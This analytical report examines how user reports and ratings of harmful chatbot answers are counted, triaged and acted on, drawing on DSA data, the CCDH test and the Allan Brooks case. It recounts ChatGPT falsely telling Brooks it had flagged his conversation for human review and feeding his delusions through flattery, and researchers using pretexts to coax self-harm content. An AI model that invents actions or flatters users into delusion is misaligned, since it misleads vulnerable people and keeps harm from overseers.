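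Rare harms hardly affect an overall score. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of Claude conversations. If all of those users switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, and rated as often as everyone else, the approval rate would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Separate scores for each topic would be more sensitive. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, so the same switch by those users could lower that topic's score by up to eight points. A provider that saw such a drop would still have to rule out a change in who was rating. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but they could not tell whether Claude, its users or the mix of raters had changed.

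A rating can also reveal harm through the conversation attached to it. Anthropic could study a whole year of conversations because it keeps rated ones longer than ordinary ones. It ran classifiers on them whether the user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and so found harms in conversations that users had rated as good. A provider looking for hidden harm should therefore read a sample of the conversations that received a thumbs-up. If OpenAI had done this for the A/B test of its April update, it would probably have seen in the transcripts the problem that its testers could only describe as feeling off. Such reviews reduce privacy, since someone who taps thumbs-up is unlikely to expect a review of their mental state.

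## Noise: mistaken, trivial and strategic reports

Many reports describe no harm, or none of the kind the recipient is looking for. Precision is the share of reports that describe such a harm. In the earlier example, users report 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 dangerous answers, a capture rate of 5%. If they send 60 reports in all, precision is 83%. If the provider then puts a large red report button under every answer, it might receive 10,000 reports, 300 of them about dangerous answers. The capture rate would rise to 30% and precision would fall to 3%.

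### How a small error rate swamps triage

Providers can also measure precision after triage, among the reports that staff pick out for closer review. The following numbers are illustrative. A provider receives 100,000 reports a week, of which 2%, or 2,000, are serious. Its triage catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. Each week reviewers therefore receive:

- 1,800 serious reports (90% of 2,000)
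- 4,900 false alarms (5% of 98,000)

After triage, 1,800 of the 6,700 reports that reach reviewers are serious, or about 27%, compared with 2% of the unsorted pile. The rest are false alarms. Reviewing all 6,700 at ten minutes each would take 28 full-time staff. Triage also discards 200 serious reports.

If *s* is the serious share, *c* the share of serious reports that triage catches and *f* the share of other reports that it wrongly passes, then:

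precision = *s* × *c* ÷ (*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

The table keeps the same triage and changes only the serious share.

| Serious share of 100,000 reports | Serious reports passed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

As serious reports become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, so precision falls. Catastrophic misuse would be rarer than any of the rates in the table. When 2% of reports are serious, catching every one of them would raise precision only from 27% to 29%. Reducing the share of non-serious reports that are wrongly passed on from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%. A provider that wants better precision should therefore find out where the noise comes from.

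### Four sources of noise

Some people mistakenly report, in good faith, content that breaks no rule. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline for child sexual abuse material, analysts check every report by hand. According to its *Where Our Reports Come From*, the IWF received 153,485 reports from outside sources in 2025 and confirmed 15% as criminal. Many reports from the public turn out to concern pornography in which adult performers are styled to look much younger. The mistake is understandable, since even the analysts need training to judge ages.

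The 15% covers reports from police forces, companies and other hotlines as well as the public, so the rate for the public alone may differ. It also counts some correct reports as failures because the material had disappeared before an analyst looked. Rates differed widely between two smaller channels. IWF confirmed 880 of 8,374 reports (11%) from the portals it runs for countries without a hotline, and 1,261 of 2,078 (61%) from services through which children report sexual images of themselves. The gap suggests that the reporter's own knowledge matters, since children reporting their own images know how old they are.

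Users may report an answer as harmful because they dislike it, and an angry user may choose the most serious label on the form. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to confirm that a diet cures cancer can flag the answer as harmful when the chatbot says no. Outcome figures cannot show how often this happens, because a rejected report could come from a user who was mistaken or from one who was merely annoyed.

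According to Social Media Today, TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, but they concerned only 30,128 items. Nearly half of the reports were therefore repeats. At the IWF, the confirmed share of reports rises from 15% to 25% if it includes correct reports of pages that analysts already knew about, which implies that there were about 16,000 such reports.

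Duplicate reports are less of a nuisance than false ones. Meta applies its first decision to later notices about the same item. Duplicates can also be useful. IWF analysts, for example, learned from a surge of public reports about one website that a type of offending was spreading. Social networks can match duplicates by the item's address, but chatbot providers cannot match differently worded conversations this way.

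In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of false complaints against people who publicly criticised the government, to get them thrown off Facebook. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed an organisation that helps the owners of credible accounts recover them after others have used reporting or takedown tools against them.

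Shared conversations and custom GPTs are easier to target with mass reports than private chats, where only one person has seen each answer. A group that wanted a model to stop discussing a subject could also ask it about that subject thousands of times and flag every answer.

In the worked example, a campaign of false reports could delay the review of serious ones. If attackers add 50,000 false reports in a week and triage passes the usual 5%, reviewers get 2,500 more false alarms and precision drops from 27% to 20%. If the false reports are convincing enough that half pass, reviewers get 25,000 more false alarms and precision drops below 6%. The 1,800 serious reports would still be in the queue, but reviewers would need almost five times as long to get through it.

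### How often platforms act on notices

Transparency reports under the DSA give the best public figures on the outcomes of user reports. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025 and breaks down Article 16 notices by what the sender alleged. The percentages and totals here are calculated from its figures.

| Alleged problem | Notices from users | Notices that led to action | Share |
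|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 129,103 | 45,392 | 35% |
| Defamation | 189,747 | 30,336 | 16% |
| Privacy | 48,135 | 6,793 | 14% |
| Other illegal content | 286,903 | 44,040 | 15% |
| All | 653,888 | 126,561 | 19% |

Intellectual property notices did best, perhaps because a rights holder can often show that a picture or a brand is theirs. Whether a post defames someone depends on context and on whether it is true.

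The 19% share does not mean that 81% of senders were wrong. Meta checks a notice against its own rules first and considers the law only if the content complies with them. Over 95% of the actions in the table were removals under Meta's rules, and only 5,175 notices led Meta to restrict content as allegedly illegal.

*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati of platforms' reports for July to December 2025, found that Facebook took 9 actions for every 100 items that users reported as illegal, compared with 17 for Pinterest, 19 for Instagram, 53 for YouTube and 64 for X. These rates don't directly measure how accurate users' reports are, since a low figure may reflect careless users, a platform that sets a high bar for acting or a different way of counting. The apparent halving of Facebook's rate from the first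 half of 2025 may also reflect a difference in counting, because Meta's earlier figures count notices and the Danish ones count items.

The number of reports a platform lists can change drastically when it changes how it counts them. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that Snapchat's figure for reports of sexual exploitation and abuse of minors fell from about 50,000 a month to about 100 after the EU introduced standard templates and Snapchat changed its method.

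Platforms' decisions are also an imperfect measure of whether a report was right. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The overall error rate should be lower, since people presumably appeal the decisions that look most wrong. But given tens of millions of reversals, a platform's refusal to act does not prove that a report was bad.

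Platforms remove far more content on their own initiative than in response to notices, partly because of spam. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million posts and other ordinary items from Facebook in the EU on its own initiative, about 190 for every notice that led to action. Nearly half were spam, which few people would bother to report under a legal procedure. TikTok told the EU that 96.3% of the content it removed came down before any user reported it. Software finds far more rule-breaking than users do, but it might not have found the particular items that users reported.

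### Trusted flaggers and suspensions

The DSA tries to reduce noise by giving priority to reports from those with proven expertise and by requiring platforms to suspend processing reports from those who abuse the system.

Under Article 22, national regulators accredit expert organisations as trusted flaggers, and platforms must deal with their notices first. Each must show that it is competent, independent of the platforms and accurate, and it may report only within its own field. A regulator can withdraw the status if an organisation's notices are imprecise or poorly supported. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that accreditation had taken its staff more than 200 hours.

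One of the best results comes from Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger. It sent platforms 29,640 notices in 2025, and they removed the content in 97% of cases, according to Better Internet for Kids. On Facebook, 317 of 401 trusted flagger notices (79%) led to action in the first half of 2025, compared with 19% of notices from ordinary users. The 79% excludes 339 notices that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action. Including all of them would lower the rate to 43%.

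Such figures depend on the subject as well as on expertise, because some subjects are easier to judge. A flagger with a very high success rate told Sekwenz and her co-authors that intellectual property was "a little more black and white" than political content. Another flagger was certain that a post broke specific laws, but received a reply saying that it did not violate the platform's terms.

Giving trusted flaggers priority may also make little practical difference. Facebook's median time to act was 8.4 hours for trusted flaggers and 9.2 hours for everyone else. In heise online's *Digital Services Act*, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations complains that Facebook took seven days to react to a fake animal sanctuary selling supposedly handmade cow shoes. AliExpress deleted nothing in response to the federation's three reports in 2025, although one concerned a toy that is banned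 throughout the EU. The federation has also filed a complaint about Google.

Flaggers spend much of their time on forms. The seven organisations that Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin interviewed described limits of 10 or 20 links per report, and one platform sent an access link that expired after an hour. e-Enfance (2026), a French child protection group with trusted flagger status, sorts companies into six levels of compliance. Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay are in the top level and have dedicated portals that track each notice. Snapchat, Google and Telegram are in the next level and have a special form or e-mail address. Accreditation brings no money, so several organisations do this work on top of their other duties.

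The link limits also affect the statistics. The Danish study gives Facebook only 3 actions per 100 items that trusted flaggers reported in the second half of 2025, far below Meta's earlier 79%. The same study puts the number of notices at 366 a month, or about 2,200 in all, and Trujillo and colleagues list 1,116 actions, which is about one action for every two notices. Both rates can be right if a typical notice contained about 17 links, which would fit a form that takes up to 20.

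The trusted flagger scheme is also small. Trusted flaggers sent the eight platforms about 795 notices a month in late 2025, while users reported more than 400,000 items. The scheme covers only causes that have an organisation willing to act as a flagger.

Article 23 of the DSA requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning and for a reasonable period, the processing of notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must also publish how many users they suspend for misuse, according to the European Commission. The rule suits a single person with a grudge but does little against a thousand people who each send one false report, since none of them does so frequently. It is also hard to apply to anonymous reporters, because the platform may not be able to connect their earlier notices. KPMG compared independent audits of DSA compliance and found that Articles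 22 and 23 were among those that drew the most negative opinions.

The two articles may not help AI providers, because they apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. e-Enfance considers private messaging services to be outside Article 22. Even if Article 16 covers a private ChatGPT answer, a trusted flagger probably could not demand priority for a notice about it.

### An experiment in helping reporters

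Helping people file better reports is another way to cut noise. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people in Germany. Each looked through 12 posts on a mock social network, ten of them harmless and two that broke German criminal law, for example by showing a banned symbol or inciting hatred. Participants had to report the illegal posts through a form modelled on Facebook's, choose the legal clause and explain their reasons in writing.

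A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one clause suggested by the AI with a short rationale, the conventional kind of AI explanation. The rest saw arguments for and against several clauses, but no recommendation. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one of the illegal posts and deliberately wrong for the other. The table gives the share of people who chose the right clause.

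| AI advice | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 82% |
| Wrong | 46% | 74% |

When the AI was wrong, weighing arguments protected people far better than reading a single suggestion, especially when the wrong clause was a plausible near miss. When the AI was right, the five-point difference between the two designs was not statistically significant, but the study could not show that they were equally good. People with a single suggestion were faster, taking a median of about 3 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 56 seconds for people weighing arguments.

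If these figures are accurate, the for-and-against design gives more correct clauses overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. The single suggestion does slightly better below that rate. A provider would need to know its assistant's error rate before choosing.

Neither kind of help improved the written justifications. Two trained raters scored each explanation on coverage of the legal elements, depth of reasoning, consideration of proportionality and overall quality, and the three groups did not differ reliably on any of these. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the assistant helped people pick a better option but not build an argument, and that the form's structured fields may already have improved everyone's explanations. A report may therefore arrive for triage under the right heading but with no more evidence than before.

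The experiment's accuracy tests compared the two assistants only with each other, so they do not show how much either improves accuracy over having no assistant. The researchers also excluded people for reporting harmless posts, so the results are a poor guide to whether an assistant would reduce false reports.

### Does AI triage remove the noise or move it?

An AI model can read 100,000 reports a week and could lower the share of harmless reports that reach reviewers, which is the most effective way to improve precision. Platforms already rely on such software to moderate content. TikTok told the EU that its systems acted on 93.8% of rule-breaking content without human review in the second half of 2025, and that 97.6% of those decisions were correct. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Social Media Today. If the error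 rate stayed the same, more than two million of the automatic removals were wrong.

High precision can also hide a large number of misses. Facebook reports a precision of 96% for its automated moderation, alongside the recall of 52% mentioned earlier. Software can achieve that combination by acting only on clear cases. Suppose the provider in the worked example installs a cautious triage model that passes only 1% of the harmless reports but catches only 52% of the serious ones. Precision nearly doubles, from 27% to 51%, but the number of serious reports discarded rises from 200 to 960 a week.

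Reviewers would probably welcome the new model, because they would see fewer false alarms and would never see the discarded reports. In that case AI triage has partly replaced the noise in reports with the model's own errors, which are harder to notice. These errors are also less varied than those of human reporters, because a model that misunderstands a Latvian idiom will do so in every report that contains it. There may be few human moderators for the languages the model misunderstands. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that Facebook and Instagram together list 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators and two who speak Latvian.

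Automation also seems weakest where reports most need judgement. Software made 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the first half of 2025, but only 15% of its removals for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement. A report that someone is using a chatbot to plan an attack is more like a report of violence and incitement than one of spam. Senders can also word a report to trigger or avoid an alarm from the model that reads it.

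A provider can estimate these hidden errors by having people read a random sample of the reports that triage rejected. In the worked example, 1,000 rejected reports would contain about two serious ones under the original triage and about ten under the cautious model, a large enough difference to raise suspicion. The check becomes much weaker as serious reports become rarer. If only 0.1% of reports are serious and triage discards 10 of those a week, a sample of 1,000 rejected reports would contain no serious ones about nine times out of ten.

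## What happens after a report arrives

Triage only determines which reports somebody reads. Staff must then check each of those reports, decide what to do and do it. Sometimes they must also reply to the reporter or tell the authorities. The table shows these steps for one report, sent by the pharmacist who found that a chatbot gets doses wrong whenever a question mentions a child's weight.

| Step | What the provider does | How the step can fail |
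|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Confirms that the report arrived | The pharmacist cannot prove having sent it |
| Triage | Sorts it by type and urgency | It lands among complaints about tone |
| Reproduction | Asks the model the same questions again | The model has changed, or gives a different answer each time |
| Decision | Compares the answers with its own rules and the law | A wrong dose may break neither |
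| Repair | Retrains the model, adds a filter or changes its instructions | The fix covers only the wording in the report |
| Answer to the reporter | Explains the outcome | The pharmacist hears nothing and stops reporting |
| Report to authorities | Files one if the law requires it | Nobody connects the flaw with a child in hospital |

The order can change when a report concerns a person who seems to be planning an attack. Staff then have to read that person's conversations instead of rerunning a prompt, and they may need to call the police before doing anything else.

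### What OpenAI does with a report

OpenAI has published information on most of these steps for ChatGPT. According to its web form, *Report Content*, people who submit a report should get a message confirming that it arrived. Automated systems and a trained team then review the report, according to an OpenAI help page. Reviewers first check the content against OpenAI's terms. They consider the law only if the content complies with those terms and the reporter has alleged that it is illegal.

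The remedies that OpenAI listed for 2024 deal mostly with things that users make or share. Staff can close an account, disable a shared link, restrict a custom GPT, block a search result or delete a forum post, but none of these changes the model. The closest thing to a model repair is on the company's current help page, where OpenAI states that its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content and apply filters so that ChatGPT relies less on unreliable sources. That could fix a wrong dose that came from a bad web page, but probably not one that the model produced unaided. OpenAI does repair its models, as when it rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the steps it describes for handling a single report do not lead to such repairs.

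OpenAI promises to notify the content's owner if it takes action, but it doesn't promise to notify the reporter. Its page about the UK's Online Safety Act says that it follows up with reporters only if it needs more information or has some to share. Most reporters can therefore expect to hear nothing after the first confirmation, even if OpenAI acts on their report. Where Article 16 of the DSA applies, reporters are entitled to a decision, but established platforms often fail to meet this duty. KPMG found that 43% of the independent audits for 2024/2025 gave a negative opinion on it, the highest share for any provision.

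OpenAI's published handling times can also be misleading, because OpenAI calculates the median for a category of reports from the medians of its subcategories, without weighting them by the number of reports. If three subcategories have medians of 1, 2 and 300 hours, the category's published median is 2 hours, even if 90% of the reports are in the slowest subcategory.

The best-developed route to the authorities is for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company filed 126,597 reports from January to June 2026. OpenAI scans uploaded images and videos for this material, so most of the reports probably began with automated detection, but the total does not separate these from cases that users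 reported. The total also overstates the number of cases, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or picture.

### Twenty reports and one reply

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's reporting form as a user. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to act in the European Union*, researchers opened a ChatGPT account as Mimi, a fictional 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and used a VPN so that the account appeared to be in Ireland. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT hesitated, they sometimes gave a harmless-sounding reason for asking. Its answers included fictional suicide notes and diets with dangerously few calories.

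The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one, choosing "Violence and self-harm" as the reason, and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. The only reply came on 24 September. It did not identify the report it was answering, address the harmful answers or include any next steps for Mimi.

One reply to 20 reports is good evidence of poor communication. A real 13-year-old would not have known whether anyone had read 19 of her reports, and if OpenAI's form already promised a confirmation at the time, the company broke that promise. The single reply is weaker evidence about how often OpenAI replies in general. Even if the 20 reports were independent trials, one reply would be consistent with a true reply rate of up to about 25%. The reports were hardly independent, since they came from one account on one day. OpenAI may have merged them into a single case and sent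 one reply for all, which would also explain why the reply named no report.

The test cannot show that OpenAI did nothing, because its staff could have added a filter or passed the conversations to a training team without telling Mimi. CCDH could have asked ChatGPT the same questions a month later to check for a fix, but it describes no such retest. Even if the answers had improved, it would have been hard to attribute the change to the reports, because OpenAI changes ChatGPT often. A stronger test would collect harmful answers on many unrelated topics, report half of them, and later ask all the questions again to compare the reported half with the unreported half.

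CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI. The company's general policy is to follow up only when it has a reason to, which would explain silence about the outcome of a report but not the missing confirmations. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered the test for the news service MLex while the European Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT under the DSA. The Commission has since designated it. CCDH (2026) asks the EU to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots.

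### Allan Brooks's reports

Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who came to believe he had discovered a way to break the internet, received replies to his reports. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, read more than a million words of Brooks's ChatGPT conversations with his permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened in May 2025, when Brooks realised that the chatbot had been feeding his delusions for nearly a month.

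Brooks told ChatGPT that somebody needed to report this to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review. When Brooks doubted this, it claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later he asked about the report's status, and ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and marked the conversation for human review.

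All of this was invented. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by e-mail that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler told Fortune (2025) that he found the pretence "very disturbing and scary". Another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed he was messaging OpenAI's executives through the chatbot.

A false confirmation can do more damage than silence, which at least gave Mimi a reason to write again. A user who believes that staff are already reviewing a "high-severity incident" is unlikely to look for the real form. The report then never enters the provider's system and is missing from every count of notices and flags.

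Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering full transcripts. He described how ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands and had urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. After some automated messages, he received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He answered that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked support to pass it to the safety or legal team. The next message explained in general terms why chatbots make things up and advised him to press thumbs-down on problematic answers. He wrote a third time, attaching excerpts, and again got no reply that dealt with the details.

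Brooks had found a channel and sent a detailed report with evidence, which few users do. His report failed at triage because support treated it as a question about settings. Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, many of whom are not equipped to deal with people in crisis, and acknowledges the enormous volume of questions OpenAI gets. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT had sent Brooks. The company could have used such tools to find the case without any report, or to move Brooks's e-mail to the front of the queue.

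According to Santa Clara University, OpenAI published a post in autumn 2025 claiming that its work on such conversations had succeeded. Adler had already warned that AI companies tend to publish findings that reflect well on them. By May 2026, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) listed reasoning models among the systems the company uses to find harmful content. These systems might now detect a conversation like Brooks's before the user complains.

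The change to the complaint route is less reassuring. OpenAI now directs EU users who want to contact the company to an AI chat interface, with a telephone number as an alternative. Someone in Brooks's position might again begin by reporting a chatbot's behavior to a chatbot. If OpenAI has connected the interface to a real escalation system, the promise that ChatGPT made to Brooks would now be true, but the company's description of the interface does not make clear whether it has.

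### How much a right to complain adds

Social media users in the EU have legal rights that Brooks and Mimi could not be sure they had. These users can demand a decision, challenge it through the platform's internal complaint system and then go to an independent dispute settlement body. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, tested all three stages on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X from April 2024 to July 2025. For *Rights without reach*, HateAid's staff reported 301 items that lawyers had judged very likely to be illegal, such as incitement to hatred and criminal insults. They followed up with 134 internal complaints and 50 dispute proceedings.

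Platforms removed 44% of the items after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. After HateAid had used every remedy, 57% had been removed. The 184 complaints and proceedings therefore led to the removal of roughly 35 more items, about one for every five attempts.

HateAid's internal complaints succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. If it made half of its 134 complaints in each year, successes fell from about 16 to about 5. In 2025, no complaint to Instagram or TikTok succeeded, while X accepted 21%. The table gives the share of items each platform removed after a report and any internal complaint.

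| Platform | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| X | About 74% | About 74% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% |

The fall at Facebook and Instagram coincided with Meta loosening its own rules in January 2025. The looser rules should not have affected illegal content, but HateAid found that comments similar to those Facebook had removed in 2024 stayed up in 2025.

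HateAid notes that these figures are not representative, because its staff chose the items. Its judgement of what was illegal seems to have been sound, though. The dispute bodies decided 25 of the 50 cases and confirmed that the content was illegal in 20 of them. They ruled against HateAid in one, and in the other four the platform had already removed the content. Platforms then complied with about two thirds of the removal requests. The bodies left the other 25 cases undecided for at least 90 days, the normal legal limit. One body, ADROIT in Malta, decided none of its 11 cases.

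HateAid also found that YouTube confirmed receipt of every report but gave no decision on 48% of them in 2024 and 34% in 2025. Facebook and Instagram send an e-mail with a reference number and a copy of the report. TikTok and X send confirmations without a number, so a user with several open reports cannot tell which one a message concerns, and a user who never gets a decision has nothing to show a court. CCDH likewise could not tell which of its reports OpenAI's single reply concerned.

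In January 2026, Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, presented the figures to the Commission and asked what it would do and by when (*Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026).

Someone reporting a private chatbot answer may not achieve even the modest gains HateAid did, because the DSA's rules on complaints, dispute bodies and trusted flaggers apply only to online platforms.

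### Reports to companies with few staff

In October 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four companies, much smaller than OpenAI, that run AI companions, chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the following company figures for user reports confirmed as breaches of their terms worldwide from July to September 2025. eSafety did not verify the companies' answers.

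| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm | Trust and safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | No rule against it | 47 | No rule against it | 0 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Sixteen of Character.AI's 37 staff were moderators, so each had about five confirmed reports per working day. That is a light load if most reports are confirmed, but if only 2% are, each moderator would have to review more than 250 a day. The actual load is unclear because the figures cover only confirmed reports.

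All 47 of Chub AI's reports came from trusted flaggers. Its terms did not mention pornography or the encouragement of self-harm, so no rule prohibited an answer that encouraged self-harm, and the company took no action on such material. Low numbers at these services may therefore result from gaps in their rules rather than an absence of harm.

Character.AI and Chai said they removed the content and banned the account when users reported abusive, self-harm or pornographic images. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it passed child abuse material on to NCMEC or the police. Chai has since told eSafety that it upgraded its user reporting system.

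All four services also ran partly or wholly on models that other companies or volunteers had built or adapted. About two thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial ones. If a user reports a dangerous answer from one of these, Nomi can filter it in its own app, but every other product that uses the model will still have the flaw unless Nomi tells the developer. Nomi has seven employees and nobody dedicated to safety, so it is not well placed to pass on such reports.

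### Reading reports together

Most of these steps concern one report at a time. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that a provider should also read reports together, because one bad experience may be a fluke while many similar ones suggest a fault in the system. The researchers, from the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses, call this aggregated individual reporting. Their scheme involves three entities:

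- the evaluated system, such as ChatGPT or a program that writes up doctors' appointments
- the affected population, meaning everyone entitled to report, which might include users' relatives
- the mechanism administrator, which collects the reports and may be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity

People report specific experiences with an AI system, and the reporting channel's administrator aggregates the reports over time to work out how the system behaves. The administrator acts if the aggregated reports meet an evaluation condition, which is a pattern that the administrator has decided should trigger a response. For ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues suggest returning to the previous model if reports show widespread behaviour that threatens safety, such as dangerous flattery. The American vaccine safety system similarly looks for side effects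 that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

This condition distinguishes the scheme from a complaints desk. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found troubling trends in the complaints database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from it. An AI provider could likewise reply politely to every user like Mimi or Brooks and never notice that they were describing the same fault. Dai and colleagues also know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

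### When 40 reports a week become 70

Suppose that a provider receives an average of 40 flags a week about wrong medicine doses, and that it receives 70 in the week after a model update. If reports arrive at random and independently of one another, weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The square root of 40 is about 6.3, so the rise is

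(70 − 40) ÷ 6.3 ≈ 4.7 standard deviations.

Chance alone would produce 70 or more reports in a week about once in 90,000 weeks, so a provider could reasonably use 70 as the threshold for investigating the update. A lower threshold would cause frequent false alarms if the provider monitors many categories. A threshold of 59 reports, three standard deviations above the average, would be reached by chance in about 0.3% of weeks. That is once every six or seven years for one category, but about 30 times a year across 200 categories of the same size.

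The calculation rules out luck, but it does not show that the update was the cause. The number of reports is the number of harmful answers multiplied by the capture rate, so a change in either can produce the same 70 reports.

| Week | Harmful answers | Capture rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| The update made the model worse | 1,750 | 4% | 70 |
| A news story made users more watchful | 1,000 | 7% | 70 |

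If a newspaper story about someone poisoned by following a chatbot's advice appears in the same week as a model update, more users will check their doses and more will think it worthwhile to report a problem, even if the model is no better or worse than before.

User growth can have the same effect more slowly. The past year's growth in EU users of ChatGPT search would turn 40 reports a week into about 62, even if the model and people's habits stayed the same. The provider therefore needs to count reports per conversation.

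Reports also come in clusters. If each upset user sends five reports, the standard deviation of the count rises from 6.3 to about 14, and a jump from 40 to 70 is only 2.1 standard deviations. The 20 reports that CCDH sent from one account in one day would make up two thirds of that rise.

The provider can tell these explanations apart if it releases the update to some users first. A news story reaches users of both versions, so a rise in reports only among users of the new version points to the update. Staff can also ask both versions the reported questions and compare the doses they give. An outside administrator could rerun the questions if the old version was still available, but usually would not know which users had which version or how many conversations there had been.

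### Unknown problems and unwilling administrators

Dai and colleagues' main argument for the scheme is that reports reveal what they call "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody thought to test for. Users know things about their own work and lives that a company's testers do not. During the GPT-4o episode, people posted examples ranging from worse performance on quantitative tasks to support for flat-earth beliefs. Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts on Twitter aggregated these complaints and showed OpenAI that many people shared them. Reddit threads about users' spiritual delusions appeared at about the same time but led to no comparable response. The researchers suspect this was partly because Reddit presents individual stories, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

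The comparison supports a purpose-built system, because social media favours faults that are funny or shocking. A wrong dose that affects only children on one medicine will not go viral. The comparison is weaker evidence that reports uncover unknown problems, because some of OpenAI's testers had already felt that the April model was off. Users revealed how serious the fault was more than that it existed. The argument also covers only problems that users can recognise, so it does not apply to people who were grateful for the flattery.

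Dai and colleagues concede that reports are noisy and one-sided, that organised groups can flood a system with them, and that people may not take part. Reporting rates also differ between groups, so a fault that mostly affects people who seldom complain may never meet the condition. Statistical methods can correct for some of this, but only with assumptions about who reports. The researchers regard the remaining doubts as empirical and want people to build such systems to resolve them.

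They also worry about who runs the reporting system. A provider has the data and can change the model, but it can ignore the results or keep them private. Outsiders can publish their results but often run out of money. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports from volunteers and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching, especially for non-English speakers. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response. A customer, such as a hospital using an AI note-taker, is in between. It can see its doctors' corrections to the notes, tell them where not to rely on the tool, and press the supplier to fix the fault.

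## Whether user reports can reveal catastrophic misuse

Counting reports works when many people run into the same fault. Someone who uses a model to plan the release of a pathogen may be the only person who knows about it, so no weekly total will jump. The sceptical argument about user reports has four premises:

1. The evidence of catastrophic misuse lies in a private conversation with a model.
2. The only person in that conversation is the misuser, who gains by silence.
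3. Nobody else sees what the misuser is doing.
4. A witness who did see it would have to recognise it and then find a reporting channel.

If these premises are true, user reports will rarely reveal catastrophic misuse, however good the reporting form is. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that one of the premises often fails for the kind of catastrophe in question. A single counterexample is not enough, because the conclusion allows for exceptions.

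### How providers first found the cases they published

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have stopped, and they sometimes explain how they first learned of it. If the sceptics are right about private conversations, few of these cases should have begun with a user's report. The table covers 30 cases from four 2026 reports: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

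| Cases | Number | Company's own detection or investigation | Tip from another organisation | User report | Origin not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, influence operations | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, conventional weapons | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic, biology | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, mostly scams and influence operations | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| All | 30 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 14 |

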